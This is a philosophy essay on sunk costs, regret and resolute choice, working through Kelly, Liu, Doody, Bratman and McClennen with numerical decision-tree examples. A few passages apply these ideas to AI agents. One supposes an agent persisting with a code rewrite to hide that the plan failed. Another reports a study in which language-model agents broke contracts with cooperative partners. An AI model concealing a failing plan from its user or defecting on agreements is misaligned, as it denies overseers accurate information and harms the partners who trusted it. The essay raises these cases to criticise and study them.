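Ben should then choose the charity, although the law firm is the better job. Partial redemption would also be enough if it removed more than 40 percent of the weight of his drinking years, since the charity has to make up a difference of 20 out of a possible 50. If those years had been worth only −15, even complete redemption wouldn't make up the difference. The bigger the past loss, the stronger the reason to redeem it, and the textbook rule excludes exactly this kind of influence. Liu offers no way to measure these weights, so the numbers are only an illustration of how such a reason could change a decision.

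Liu's method does avoid one absurd result. If redemption were a bonus, people would have a reason to ruin part of their lives in order to redeem it later. Under her rule, a person who creates a loss of 50 and then redeems it completely is only back where she started.

The philosopher Ian Dunkle objects that redemption stories play down real hardship and can even excuse oppression. Liu can reply that she doesn't deny how bad the hardship was when it happened. But she does say it was less bad for the life as a whole, and Dunkle thinks seeing it this way is a delusion.

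Liu also warns against looking only at what can be redeemed. Her example is Michael, a student who prefers biology but has taken courses that count only toward engineering. She stipulates that both degrees would take the same time and money to finish, so his courses save him nothing. If the two majors would benefit him equally, he should choose engineering because it makes use of his earlier work. If biology would benefit him more, he has to weigh the extra benefit against what engineering would redeem, rather than simply choose the major that uses the most credits.

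### Hiding a lost bet

Doody thinks that people who honor sunk costs are often trying to hide "diachronic misfortune" rather than redeem anything. You suffer diachronic misfortune when your choices over time lead to an outcome you like less than one you could have reached by choosing differently. If you buy an opera ticket for $100 and then stay home, you would have done better to stay home without buying it. You may have chosen rationally at every step and just had bad luck. Going to the opera doesn't undo the misfortune, since you would still rather be at home with the $100, but it hides the misfortune from other people, who will see you use the ticket you bought.

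Doody tests this with the example of a raincoat. The forecast for your camping trip is bad, so you rent an expensive raincoat, but the sun shines all weekend. You feel no pressure to wear it, even though, as with the opera ticket, you paid for something you turned out not to want. Doody says the cases differ because other people can see the weather but can't see whether you feel like going to the opera. Going to the opera can therefore hide that your purchase turned out badly, while wearing a raincoat in the sunshine would draw attention to it.

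Kelly can explain the raincoat too, because wearing it in the sun would achieve nothing. He has more trouble with the buyer who wanted only the option of going to the opera. Doody points out that it is unclear how the buyer would achieve what he paid for by sitting through an opera he doesn't feel like seeing. Doody also cites experiments in which people were more likely to persist if they felt personally responsible for a bad initial decision, and less likely to persist once it was clear that going on would be worse than never having started. He admits that other theories could explain these results.

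Doody has a plausible explanation of why people feel pressure to persist, but it is less clear that he has justified persisting. He compares the wish for a flattering story to a taste for sweetness. We like sweet things because sugar helped our ancestors survive, but nobody thinks it unreasonable to enjoy a calorie-free sweetener. Likewise, he thinks, it can be reasonable to want a flattering story even when it wins us no teammates. But a similar history could explain a taste for revenge, and few people would call revenge reasonable on that ground. Doody also needs to claim that a desire of this kind gives us a reason to act on it unless something is wrong with the desire.

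Doody returns to the eye-poking objection with the example of an opera ticket that will explode if its owner doesn't use it. The owner should go, but not because of the $100 already spent. Doody replies that in his own case, the link between wasting the ticket and the bad result is much tighter. An unused ticket could easily fail to explode, but if you paid for it and stay home, you can't help revealing your misfortune. This seems too strong for someone who bought the ticket in secret. Doody would answer that we also tell these stories to ourselves. But he grants in a footnote that it is hard to convince yourself that nothing went wrong if you know you are trying to hide it. Someone who accepts his argument and consciously acts on it may therefore lose much of the private benefit.

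In Doody's account, unlike Kelly's, admitting that you changed your mind removes the reason to honor a sunk cost. If you tell your friends that you bought the ticket on a hunch and no longer want to go, you have nothing left to hide. But Hillary can tell everyone that she would never start her canal today and still want her ten years of digging to have led to something. Doody's account seems to better explain why people feel they must use their tickets, while Kelly's seems to better justify finishing serious work. Doody accepts the textbook advice for anyone who mainly wants to make as much money as possible.

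### Can any persistence be excused?

All these accounts face the problem that Gustafsson's limit on redescribing outcomes is meant to prevent. The man with the $120 ticket prefers the second band to the first, but he may also prefer using his ticket to hear the first band over wasting it and hearing the second. Kauppinen points out that these preferences are consistent, so consistency alone can't show that he is irrational to honor the sunk cost.

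John Broome faced a similar problem when he defended the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. He answered that a preference between two options is rational only if they differ in some good or bad respect. Kauppinen applies this to sunk costs. He argues that using the ticket does the ticket-holder no good, so the ticket-holder can't rationally prefer an evening with a worse band because it includes using the ticket.

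This restriction rules out, for example, the claim of a gambler who has lost $1,000 and says that his next win will redeem his losses. His lost bets won't help him win, so they don't meet Kelly's condition. They took no skill, so Kauppinen would see little at stake, and they taught him nothing he will use, so Liu would find no connection between the losses and the win. Doody's account is more lenient. If nobody has seen the gambler lose, a big win would let him tell a story in which he never did, and on Doody's account this gives him some reason to keep playing. Doody would have to say that the likely cost outweighs that reason.

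A defender of the textbook rule can accept Broome's restriction and still deny that finishing the canal is any better for Hillary than for the neighbor. The disagreement is then about what is good for people, which neither the restriction nor separability can settle. If redeemed effort is a real good, finishing gives Hillary something it doesn't give the neighbor, so they face different remaining decision trees and can choose differently without violating separability.

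### Sacrifices made by others

Kelly extends his argument to other people's efforts, such as a valuable project that its founders can no longer complete but someone else can. People often make the same argument about soldiers who have died in a war. But a war also kills people who never chose to make a sacrifice, and philosophers including Jeff McMahan and Elad Uzan have asked how such past harms should affect a decision to continue. Suppose a just aim would justify at most 1,000 civilian deaths, the war has already killed 900 civilians, and winning it would kill another 300. If we ignore the past deaths, as the textbook rule ignores money already spent, 300 is within the limit, but a long series of failed offensives could each pass the same test, with no limit on the total. If we count all the deaths, 1,200 is too many, and we may have to give up an aim that we could now achieve with an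 acceptable number of further deaths. Neither method treats the 900 deaths as a reason to continue. An appeal to redemption would, but it makes little sense for civilians who never worked for the cause. It makes more sense for soldiers who volunteered, though even then other people would have to die to redeem their sacrifice.

### What kind of agent has these reasons

Kauppinen's argument relies on Jerry, Kathy and Hal each being a single person with a past, interests of their own and aims that last for years. He thinks Jerry should care about his earlier years because they were his, but allows that a large enough break in a life might make it right to speak of a "past self" instead. An AI agent that resumes a task from a summary may have had such a break. It is unclear whether it is the same agent that began the work, or whether anything is good or bad for it.

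Portmore adds a requirement, because he thinks redemption depends on sacrifice and not on effort. He compares two athletes who train equally hard for the Olympics. One loves training and has nothing he would rather do, while the other dislikes it and misses his family. Only the second will have suffered for nothing if he fails. The agent that has used two million tokens on rewriting a payment system has made something like an effort, but the money it spent was the user's, and the agent itself has sacrificed nothing unless it has interests that the work set back.

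An agent without a good of its own could still care about other people's efforts, as Kelly's argument allows. If a programmer has spent three years on the payment system, the agent might take that as a reason to finish it, so that her work will not have been in vain. But she may not see it that way. She may want to finish the system, reuse its code elsewhere, or be rid of it. The agent has little reason to guess what she wants if it can ask her.

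Doody's account rests on the history of a species whose members had to win places on teams, so having a reputation to protect isn't enough for it to apply to an agent. A language model trained on human writing might pick up the same habit of telling flattering stories, which could explain why it persists with a plan but wouldn't show that it has any reason to. The habit could also harm the people the model works for. If the agent kept rewriting the payment system to avoid revealing that the rewrite was a bad bet, it would be hiding what the programmer most needs to know to decide whether to stop it.

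## Regret as a reason to finish

Suppose Hillary doubts that finishing the canal would redeem her ten years of digging, but is sure she would regret giving up. Many people would count that expected regret as a reason to finish. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by regret.

Hillary might mean that she would feel bad, that she would judge it wrong to have stopped, or only that she would wish events had gone otherwise. Richardson (2025), in *An encompassing account of regret*, separates the emotion from the judgment. She defines the emotion as discomfort we feel when, given something we value, things seem worse than they might have been. It doesn't require a mistake. In an example she takes from Bernard Williams, we would expect a lorry driver to feel regret after hitting and injuring a child, even though he was driving perfectly safely. People can also make the judgment without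 the feeling. White (2017), in *Revelatory Regret and the Standpoint of the Agent*, says he could think it better to skip an extra cookie and still not really regret eating it.

A wish about the past need not involve any feeling either. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, points out that being glad you did something means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, which is different from feeling happy. Regret can be a preference for what would have happened otherwise. Someone who has suffered what Doody calls diachronic misfortune may have this preference while thinking she chose well at every step.

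### Avoiding a bad feeling

If giving up would make Hillary miserable for a year, the textbook rule can count that future misery against giving up, just as it can count the opera-goer's guilt. In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen applies this to the man with the $120 concert ticket. If wasting the ticket would make him feel very bad, he should use it, even if the feeling is irrational. He would then be choosing the better future, and Kauppinen agrees with Kelly that this is not honoring a sunk cost. If he could take a harmless pill to remove the feeling, he should take it and go to hear the band he prefers.

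Moller (2011) argues in *Anticipated Emotions and Emotional Valence* that the mere fact that we will later feel regretful, guilty or proud gives us "little or no reason to act". He also argues that how undesirable an emotion is depends on the sensations it involves. If so, avoiding a few pangs of regret would rarely justify the cost of finishing a canal.

Economists have tried to calculate how foreseen regret affects choices. In 1982 Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a theory in which an outcome's value depends partly on what another choice would have brought. For two options, A and B, the adjusted value of choosing A in a given state of the world is

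```
c(A) + R( c(A) − c(B) )
```

Here c is what each outcome is worth by itself, and R is the adjustment for regret. R is zero if the outcomes are equally good and negative if A turns out worse. It can be positive if A turns out better, which Loomes and Sugden call rejoicing. The agent averages the adjusted values over the states, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the option with the higher average.

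Suppose that at node 3 of the firm's tree, finishing has a 1-in-5 chance of being worth 105 and a 4-in-5 chance of being worth 5. The average is still 25, and switching is still worth a certain 30. Suppose also that the manager never rejoices, and that her regret equals the square of the shortfall divided by 100, so regret grows faster than the shortfall. If she finishes and the project does badly, she gets 25 less than she would have by switching, and her regret is 6.25. If she switches and the project would have done well, she gets 75 less than she would have by finishing, and her regret is 56.25.

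```
Finish:  25 − 4/5 × 6.25  = 20
Switch:  30 − 1/5 × 56.25 = 18.75
```

She chooses to finish the project because of regret. But her calculation doesn't include the 60 already spent, so a manager who got the half-finished project for free would make the same choice.

To count the 60 already spent, she has to compare both options with never having started. Loomes and Sugden's formula compares options that are still open, so this extends it. If the firm had declined the project at node 1, it would have kept its 60 and earned 30, for a total of 90. Finishing leaves her 85 short of that if the project does badly and not short at all if it does well, while switching leaves her 60 short for certain.

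| Compared with | Finish | Switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other open option | 20 | 18.75 | Finish |
| Never having started | −32.8 | −6 | Switch |

The result also depends on the shape of R. Suppose she compares with never having started, but feels the same 30 of regret for any shortfall. Finishing is then worth 25 − 24 = 1 and switching 30 − 30 = 0, so she finishes. This time the past expense makes the difference, because if she had spent nothing, she would have no regret after switching and would switch. Having spent 60, she accepts a lower expected payoff for a 1-in-5 chance of avoiding regret.

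Payoffs alone don't determine which comparison a person will make. Schroeder (2018), in *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper*, describes Dwight, who has spent eight years building a small company. A larger competitor offers a lot of money for it and would double everyone's salary, but plans to drop Dwight's product. Dwight turns the offer down. He could deeply regret selling if it went badly, but he doesn't expect to regret staying, even if that went badly. Schroeder attributes this difference to attention, since the product has been a large part of Dwight's life.

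Regret also depends on what a person will later know. Another of Schroeder's characters, Crystal, is a doctor ranking fellowship programs for a computerized match. She lists a famous program first, although she likes two others better, and hopes to get the second program on her list. If she does, she will know that the famous one would not have taken her, so she will have nothing to regret. Likewise, the manager may be able to switch without regret if nobody ever finds out what the project would have earned.

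### Looking back from the end of a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives regret a different role. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), he imagines that you like wine with dinner but want to work afterward. You consistently prefer one glass at every dinner to two at every dinner. But when someone offers you a second glass, you briefly prefer to drink it, just this once. You know this will keep happening, so you adopt a policy of having only one. Bratman asks whether it can be rational to keep to the policy at the moment you would rather break it.

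Bratman starts from the fact that people have limited time to think and need plans to coordinate their lives. They do better if they don't reopen every decision, so there is a presumption in favor of an existing plan. For him, this presumption only puts the burden of proof on a challenge to the plan; it doesn't make the plan an additional reason to act. A present preference for something else normally meets that burden, and he calls insisting on the plan anyway "policy worship".

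Bratman thinks the second glass is an exception because of how you will see it later. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, describes Bratman's no-regret condition as having two parts: at plan's end, you would be glad if you had stuck with your resolution, and you would regret it if you had not. Hinchman (2016), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, explains "plan's end" as the point after which your attitude toward what you did will not change. Tomorrow you will be glad if you stopped at one glass and sorry if you didn't. Bratman argues that knowing this can undermine the authority of your present preference, because an agent who makes plans normally identifies with how she will see things later.

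A failing project usually gets no such support. Suppose the firm planned to finish whatever happened, and at node 3 finishing is sure to yield 25 and switching 30. The manager will regret losing 5 if she sticks to the plan, and will have nothing to regret if she switches. Both parts of the condition fail, and her present preference for switching overrides the plan. Bratman finds the same pattern in the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays you for intending to drink a toxin, whether or not you drink it. The condition therefore supports finishing a promising novel that its author wants to drop on one dull afternoon, but not a novel that she has discovered can't work.

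Many projects fall between these cases. If finishing has a 1-in-5 chance of being worth 105, the manager can't tell at node 3 which choice she will regret. Persistence can also be rational when the condition isn't met. Holton's example is Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and vows undying commitment to whichever he is with, until neither trusts him. He would do better to commit to one of them and stay with her. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret either choice, and if he is discontented, he won't be glad of either.

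Hillary might also meet the condition for a questionable reason. She might meet both parts, being glad if she finished and sorry if she stopped, only because she hates to think of her digging as wasted. In that case, she already cares about the sunk cost. The argument can't support honoring sunk costs unless her regret would be reasonable.

### Whether regret adds anything

If Hillary's regret would be reasonable, something must make it reasonable, and she could consider that directly. Schroeder develops this point by supposing you are sure that you will regret a choice only if you then rationally believe it was wrong, and that you will be at least as well informed then as now. If you expect to regret the choice, you must already have evidence that it is wrong. Thinking about regret may help you notice that evidence, but it "cannot be more than just a heuristic".

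Expected regret can still be a good heuristic. Harman was once deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a movie, and realized she should work because she would be glad of it the next day. But people are often poor judges of what they will regret. White discusses an example from a book by Nomy Arpaly, in which Emily, a PhD student, expects to regret leaving her program and then doesn't.

Even accurate hindsight can be the wrong guide. Schroeder uses Donald Regan's case of ten miners trapped in one of two shafts as a flood approaches. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. You have no idea which shaft they are in, so blocking one would save five on average, and you should block neither. Yet you know that you will later learn where they were and think that you should have blocked that shaft. Similarly, a manager who switches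 and then learns that the project would have earned 105 may wish she had finished it, but that doesn't show that she chose wrongly.

If the regret does not reflect a reason that already exists, it is hard to see why it should guide anyone. Harman imagines a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and be glad of them. Nobody would take the drug just because they expected to be glad afterward. That gladness would be unreasonable, but reasonable gladness can mislead too. A 14-year-old who has a baby will love the child and reasonably be glad it exists, but if she waits until she is older, she can also expect to be glad she waited. Her future gladness can't be a sufficient reason for both choices.

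Bratman's condition avoids this difficulty because it also requires that she would regret choosing otherwise. Hinchman's example is harder for the condition to handle. You are about to join a cult that will make you hate your parents, and you plan to spend a week with them first to show that you love them. Going still seems perfectly sensible, even though you expect to regret the visit for the rest of your life and would have no regrets if you skipped it.

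Hinchman concludes that you should look back from an imagined future that continues the outlook you had when you made the plan, even if you don't expect to have that future. From there, you ask whether you would regret having trusted your earlier intention, however things turned out. This gives the right answer about the cult, but it seems to bring back Schroeder's point, because the imagined verdict now comes from standards you already have.

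According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman allows that foreseen regret can be misguided, so he doesn't treat avoiding it as an exceptionless rule. He thinks nothing makes it misguided in ordinary cases of temptation. He can also accept that regret adds no new reason to refuse the second glass, since the question was which of your two existing, conflicting preferences represents where you stand. Bratman also argues for the same answer without mentioning regret. The policy organizes your thought and action over time, while the urge to have a second glass organizes only this moment, so the policy has a better claim to represent where you stand. In later work he suggests that there may be rational pressure to change the present preference instead of acting against it.

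Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that the plan is needed even here. In their example, you are surfing the web when you should be writing a memo. No single extra second of surfing will keep you from finishing the memo, but you won't finish if you surf for too long. You have to stop in time, whether or not you planned when to stop. If they are right, your goal of finishing the memo explains both why you should stop and why you would regret not stopping.

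Bratman's reply is therefore more convincing for the wine than for the canal. You wanted to limit your drinking all along, and the regret you foresee shows that your craving is a brief departure from that. But Hillary may have no craving to resist. If she has calmly concluded that the canal isn't worth finishing, the regret she foresees would itself have to be a reason to finish it.

Schroeder thinks regret can sometimes give a reason to finish. People see themselves as authoring their own lives when they make large decisions, and regretting one is a failure to come to peace with that authorship. It makes sense for someone who values that peace to care which choice would threaten it. This could explain why Dwight kept his company, and why people don't agonize this way over brands of soap. The argument gives a reason only to people who value such peace, and it requires the kind of long, self-authored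 life that Kauppinen's argument also relies on.

### Evaluation without the feeling

For an AI agent that feels no regret, the R term in the manager's calculation would be zero. But its user might still feel regret. If abandoning the rewrite of her payment system would upset the programmer, the agent can take that into account.

The agent may still prefer that it had acted differently, in the sense Harman describes, or judge that it chose badly, and either is enough for it to use Bratman's test. Suppose its policy is to run the full test suite before saving a change, but late in the task it would rather skip the suite just this once. If it considers how it would assess the whole session at the end, it may find that it would endorse the policy and disapprove of the exception. If the rewrite itself has become unlikely to be worth the effort, the same exercise favors stopping.

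Predicting its own later verdict helps an agent only if it judges the choice by what it knew at the time and by standards it has reason to trust. Judging by what it learned afterward would repeat the mistake about the miners. If further training would make the agent approve of whatever it had done, its future approval would be no better a guide than the cult member's regret. And if the agent has already compared finishing with switching by sound standards, the prediction gives it no further reason to do either.

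## Resolute choice: following a plan one would no longer choose

Bratman asks how an agent will look back on its choice once the plan is over. The philosopher Edward McClennen gives more authority to the moment of planning. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he argues that an agent that adopted the best plan at the outset can rationally carry it out, even at a point where it would choose something else if it were starting fresh. He calls this resolute choice. He developed it mainly for agents whose tastes stay the same but whose attitude to risk conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard theory, which values a gamble at the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes.

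### A preference that reverses midway

Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and resembles an older paradox by the economist Maurice Allais. Lotito uses it in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* to compare the ways an agent can choose over time.

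Expected utility theory doesn't allow this combination. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, preferring the certain $2,400 means that u(2,400) is greater than 33/34 × u(2,500). Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives

```
0.34 × u(2,400)  >  0.33 × u(2,500)
```

so the agent should also prefer the 0.34 chance of $2,400, and it doesn't. Its preferences violate the axiom of independence. According to this axiom, if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a gamble that gives you A with some probability and Q otherwise to a gamble that gives you B with the same probability and Q otherwise, whatever Q is.

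Now put the choice after a chance event:

```
Chance event
├─ 66/100 ─ nothing
└─ 34/100 ─ Choice
            ├─ safe:  2,400
            └─ risky: 2,500 (33/34) or nothing (1/34)
```

At the start, planning to take the risky option gives the agent a 0.33 chance of $2,500, and planning to take the safe one gives it a 0.34 chance of $2,400. It prefers the risky plan. But if the event occurs, it will face a choice between $2,400 for certain and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, and it will prefer the safe option. Its tastes won't have changed, and it will have learned only that an event it had allowed for has occurred.

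A naive agent plans to take the risk but then takes the $2,400, so it ends up following the plan it liked less. A sophisticated agent foresees this and treats the risky plan as unavailable. Lotito gives the sophisticated agent another option at the outset, a 0.34 chance of $2,401 and otherwise $1. The agent takes this option because it is slightly better than the safe plan, though the agent likes the risky plan more than either. A resolute agent plans to take the risk and does so if the event occurs.

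How much a sophisticated agent would pay to bind itself depends on how strong its preferences are. Suppose it cares only about money but treats every probability short of certainty as 5% smaller than it is. It then values its options as follows:

| | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chance event | 0.95 × 0.34 × 2,400 = 775.20 | 0.95 × 0.33 × 2,500 = 783.75 |
| After the event has occurred | 2,400 | 0.95 × 33/34 × 2,500 ≈ 2,305 |

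At the outset, the agent would pay up to $8.55, whether or not the event occurs, to be bound to the risky plan. Once the event has occurred, it would pay almost $95 to be released. It would also pay up to $8.55 to have to choose before learning whether the event had occurred, because it would then choose the risky plan without being bound to it. Lotito notes that the economist Mark Machina considers this kind of aversion to free information a drawback of sophisticated choice.

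### McClennen's four conditions

McClennen analyzes these agents using four conditions on choice over time:

- Simple reduction: if an agent makes one choice at the start and leaves the rest to chance, it ranks its plans exactly as it ranks the outcomes and probabilities they give it.
- Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence: the agent accepts the same plans whether it picks a whole plan in one go, as if a machine would then carry it out, or has to choose step by step.
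- Dynamic consistency: at any node that an accepted plan can reach, the agent accepts exactly those continuations that belong to plans it accepted at the start.
- Separability: at any node, the agent accepts exactly the options it would accept if the tree began there and had no history.

Together, dynamic consistency and separability require an agent's original plan to match the choice it would make afresh at every node it reaches. McClennen proves that an agent satisfying all four conditions must also satisfy independence. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and faces a decision tree in which it chooses between A and B if an event occurs and gets Q otherwise.

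1. By simple reduction, it would choose A if A and B were all it had to choose between.
2. By separability, it will therefore choose A if it reaches that node in the larger tree.
3. By dynamic consistency, its plan at the start must be to choose A.
4. By coincidence, it would pick the same plan if it had to settle everything in one choice.
5. By simple reduction again, it must prefer the gamble between A and Q to the gamble between B and Q.

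The conditions also imply ordering, which requires an agent to have one complete and transitive ranking of its options, whatever else is on offer. Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* gives an example of an agent that fails this requirement. The agent doesn't know which of three states the world is in. It chooses the option with the smallest possible regret, where regret is how far its payoff falls short of the best it could have had in that state.

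| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Greatest regret with A, B and C open | Greatest regret with only A and C open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 1 | 9 | |
| C | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Suppose an agent would choose A from the options A, B and C, but would choose C if B were unavailable. It must first decide whether to take B, and if it passes B up, it then chooses between A and C. A naive agent passes up B to get A, but then chooses C, which it had ranked last. A sophisticated agent takes B. A resolute agent passes up B and takes A. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) restates McClennen's theorem for a wide range of choice rules, including ones that don't use expected values, and confirms that an agent meeting his conditions must rank all its options.

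An agent that prefers both the certain $2,400 and the 0.33 chance of $2,500 must therefore break at least one condition. In Lotito's account, each way of choosing breaks a different one:

| Agent | Plan at the start | Choice if the event occurs | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Risky | Safe | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Safe, unless it can bind itself | Safe | Coincidence |
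| Resolute | Risky | Risky | Separability |

The sophisticated agent violates coincidence because it would pick the risky plan if it could make every choice at once, but rejects that plan when it has to choose step by step.

### Why McClennen gives up separability

Separability is hard to give up. Lotito describes an example by Howard Raiffa in which you draw a ball from an urn. An orange ball wins you a fixed prize, while a white ball gives you a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Once you have drawn a white ball, it is hard to see why your choice should depend on what you would have won with an orange one.

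Machina replies that you have "consumed" a risk once you have run it, and that it can still affect how you value what is left. In the $2,400 example, such an agent would still count the 66-in-100 chance of nothing when choosing. It would be comparing the same two gambles as at the start, and would again prefer the risky one. This shows that an agent can consistently care about risks it has already run, but not that doing so is wise.

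McClennen's own argument is pragmatic. According to Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction*, McClennen thinks a principle is a requirement of rationality only if agents who violate it achieve their aims less effectively than they could have. He then argues that agents who violate separability don't do worse in this way, while sophisticated agents who respect it sometimes do. Suppose an entrepreneur offers to hold the agent to the risky plan for $5. A sophisticated agent accepts, since it would have paid up to $8.55, and ends up with either $2,495 or a loss of $5. A resolute agent follows the same plan without paying anyone and ends up with either $2,500 or nothing. It is $5 better off whatever happens, so decision theorists say that its plan dominates the sophisticated agent's.

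A sophisticated agent can choose a dominated plan even when no one is selling it anything. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray 2013) gives an example that works with small sums like these. A ball will be drawn from an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Before a coin toss, the agent can accept an offer that pays $1, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or tails and the ball is yellow. Because of the toss, the agent's chance of winning the $100 is exactly 1 in 3, whatever the mix of balls. The agent can instead wait for the toss and then bet on a color to win $100. If it bets on black after heads or yellow after tails, it also gets $2, whether or not it wins the bet.

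The agent dislikes unknown odds enough to bet on red after either toss, even without the $2. It foresees this and accepts the offer, because $1 and a 1-in-3 chance of $100 is better than that chance alone. But if it had waited and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, it would have been $1 better off in every case.

Verbeek doubts that success can settle which way of choosing is rational. The philosopher David Velleman objects that choosing a decision procedure for its good results is itself a decision, so we would already need a rational procedure for making it. Verbeek thinks this objection convinces only people who believe we discover the right procedure instead of choosing it. He also points out that we can't always say which agent succeeded. The resolute regret-minimizer gets A but would prefer C if it compared only those two, so it is unclear whether A is the best result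 by its own standards. The $5 fee is a better case for McClennen, because having $5 more in every possible outcome is better by any standard the agent has.

### A bargain between earlier and later selves

The resolute agent saves the fee only if it can keep its plan without help. The chapter *The feasibility of resolute choice* in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) discusses the objection that agents can make resolutions, but when the time comes they will choose as if they were starting fresh. If so, an agent that sets out to be resolute will end up like the naive one, and paying the entrepreneur may be the best it can do.

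McClennen pictures the agent as a series of selves, each with its own preferences. A sophisticated agent treats its later self as someone it can predict but not influence. In resolute choice, the earlier and later selves make a bargain, which McClennen expects the later self to keep only if both do better with it than without it. According to Piper's *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the proposal requires the agent to be able to defend the plan both when making it and when carrying it out.

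The $5 fee meets this test. An earlier self that can't trust its later self will pay the $5, and the later self will then face the same risky option with $5 less. Both would be better off if the earlier self could trust the later one. The option with a 0.34 chance of $2,401 fails McClennen's test. If the earlier self takes it and the event occurs, the later self gets $2,401, which it much prefers to the gamble. Only the earlier self would gain from resolute choice, so the later self has no bargain to keep.

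Even with the fee, the later self could do better by breaking the bargain and taking the $2,400. McClennen can say that an earlier self would never have left such a successor unbound. But at the node the later self is free to take the money, so Gustafsson and other defenders of separability deny that refusing it would be rational.

The test also matters when tastes change. Lotito retells a case of Hammond's about a man who would most like to try an addictive drug and then stop. His second choice is never to try it, and his last is to become an addict. Once addicted, he will prefer to continue. A naive man becomes an addict, a sophisticated one never starts, and a resolute one starts and then stops. If, once addicted, the man would rather never have started than stop now, he will gain nothing at that point from the plan to try the drug and stop, so he has little reason beforehand to expect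 that he will follow it.

McClennen's test doesn't always pick out a single plan. Lotito extends it to games in which two players move in turn and finds that some of these games have two outcomes that both players prefer to the outcome of sophisticated choice. She suggests that a theory of bargaining might decide between them.

### The toxin puzzle and Gauthier's version

In Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you would drink. Kavka rules out using side bets or hypnosis to form the intention.

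Most people would gladly be ill for a day for $1 million. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so drinking will only make you ill. A sophisticated agent knows it won't drink, so it can't form the intention, and it has no way to bind itself. A naive agent might plan to drink, but Verbeek thinks the billionaire would recognize that such plans are worthless. A resolute agent can intend to drink because it will. Its earlier and later selves both benefit, since even the later one, which has to drink, is $1 million richer than it would otherwise have been.

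David Gauthier, like McClennen, thinks drinking is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they define a rational act as one that follows the way of deliberating that best serves the agent's concerns, even when a different act would serve those concerns better at the moment of action. An agent that reconsiders every plan when the time comes to act does worse when people reward it for its intentions.

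In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier limits this by asking whether an agent that adopts a plan and carries it out can expect to do better than if it had never adopted the plan. The toxin plan passes this test, because $1 million and a day's illness is better than neither. The test rules out acting on a threat that has failed. Suppose a firm threatens a price war to keep a rival out of its market, and the rival enters anyway. A price war would then leave the firm worse off than if it had never made the threat, so it has no reason to start one.

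Bratman disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin. Drinking it fails Bratman's no-regret condition, and he doesn't think the benefit of having made a plan is enough to justify carrying it out.

Verbeek sets out the critics' more general worry. The billionaire rewards the agent for being resolute, not for anything it achieves by drinking. Perhaps this shows only that resoluteness is useful, just as believing the party line might have been useful in Stalin's Russia without that making it true. Gauthier replies that you can see that a belief would be useful and still think it unfounded, but you can't see at the time that an act would make your life go better and still think it irrational. Verbeek answers that the proper comparison is between a successful life and a large stock of true beliefs. Nobody can knowingly get more true beliefs by ignoring the evidence, so he finds no difference between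 action and belief. If he is right, the million alone can't show that drinking is rational, though drinking could still be rational.

Ordinary contracts raise a similar issue. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen discusses Gauthier's earlier claim that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of always maximizing one's own utility. A supplier that has already been paid may save money by delivering less than it promised. A customer who expects this won't sign, so a supplier that will keep its word can get contracts that a sophisticated supplier can't. This advantage depends on the customer being able to tell the two suppliers apart. If a supplier could plan to cheat and still win the same contract, it would do at least as well with that plan, and resolute choice would give it no reason to be honest.

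Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) apply resolute choice to AI agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. They count complying with a contract as rational because others will then agree to contract with the agent. They had agents built on language models negotiate and carry out supply contracts over several rounds. By default, the agents broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes. Telling them not to, or adding institutional incentives, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned considerably less.

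In Sajja and Zimmermann's model, a good contractor complies as long as the other party does, and switches to protecting itself once it sees a violation. This is still resolute choice, since the plan itself specifies what to do if the other party cheats.

### Computing a resolute plan

Computers usually solve large decision trees by dynamic programming, which uses backward induction. The method relies on Bellman's principle that, at any point in an optimal plan, the rest of the plan is optimal for the rest of the tree. Expected utility maximizers satisfy this principle because their choices are both dynamically consistent and separable.

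The method fails in the $2,400 example. It starts at the later choice, where the safe option is better, and discards the risky one before comparing any whole plans, so it misses the 0.33 chance of $2,500 that the agent most wants at the outset. One remedy is to compare every whole plan at the start, but 20 yes-or-no choices produce 2²⁰ plans, or more than a million.

Jaffray looks for methods that a computer can handle. He mainly wants to avoid dominated plans, which is a more modest aim than always carrying out the plan the earliest self likes best. In the method he calls justifiable choice, each self promises only to make decisions that belong to at least one undominated plan. The computer tries various assignments of probabilities to the possible events and, for each, uses dynamic programming to find the plan with the highest expected gain. Dynamic programming works here because expected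 gains satisfy Bellman's principle. The computer then removes every branch that none of these plans uses and works backward through the smaller tree with the agent's real preferences.

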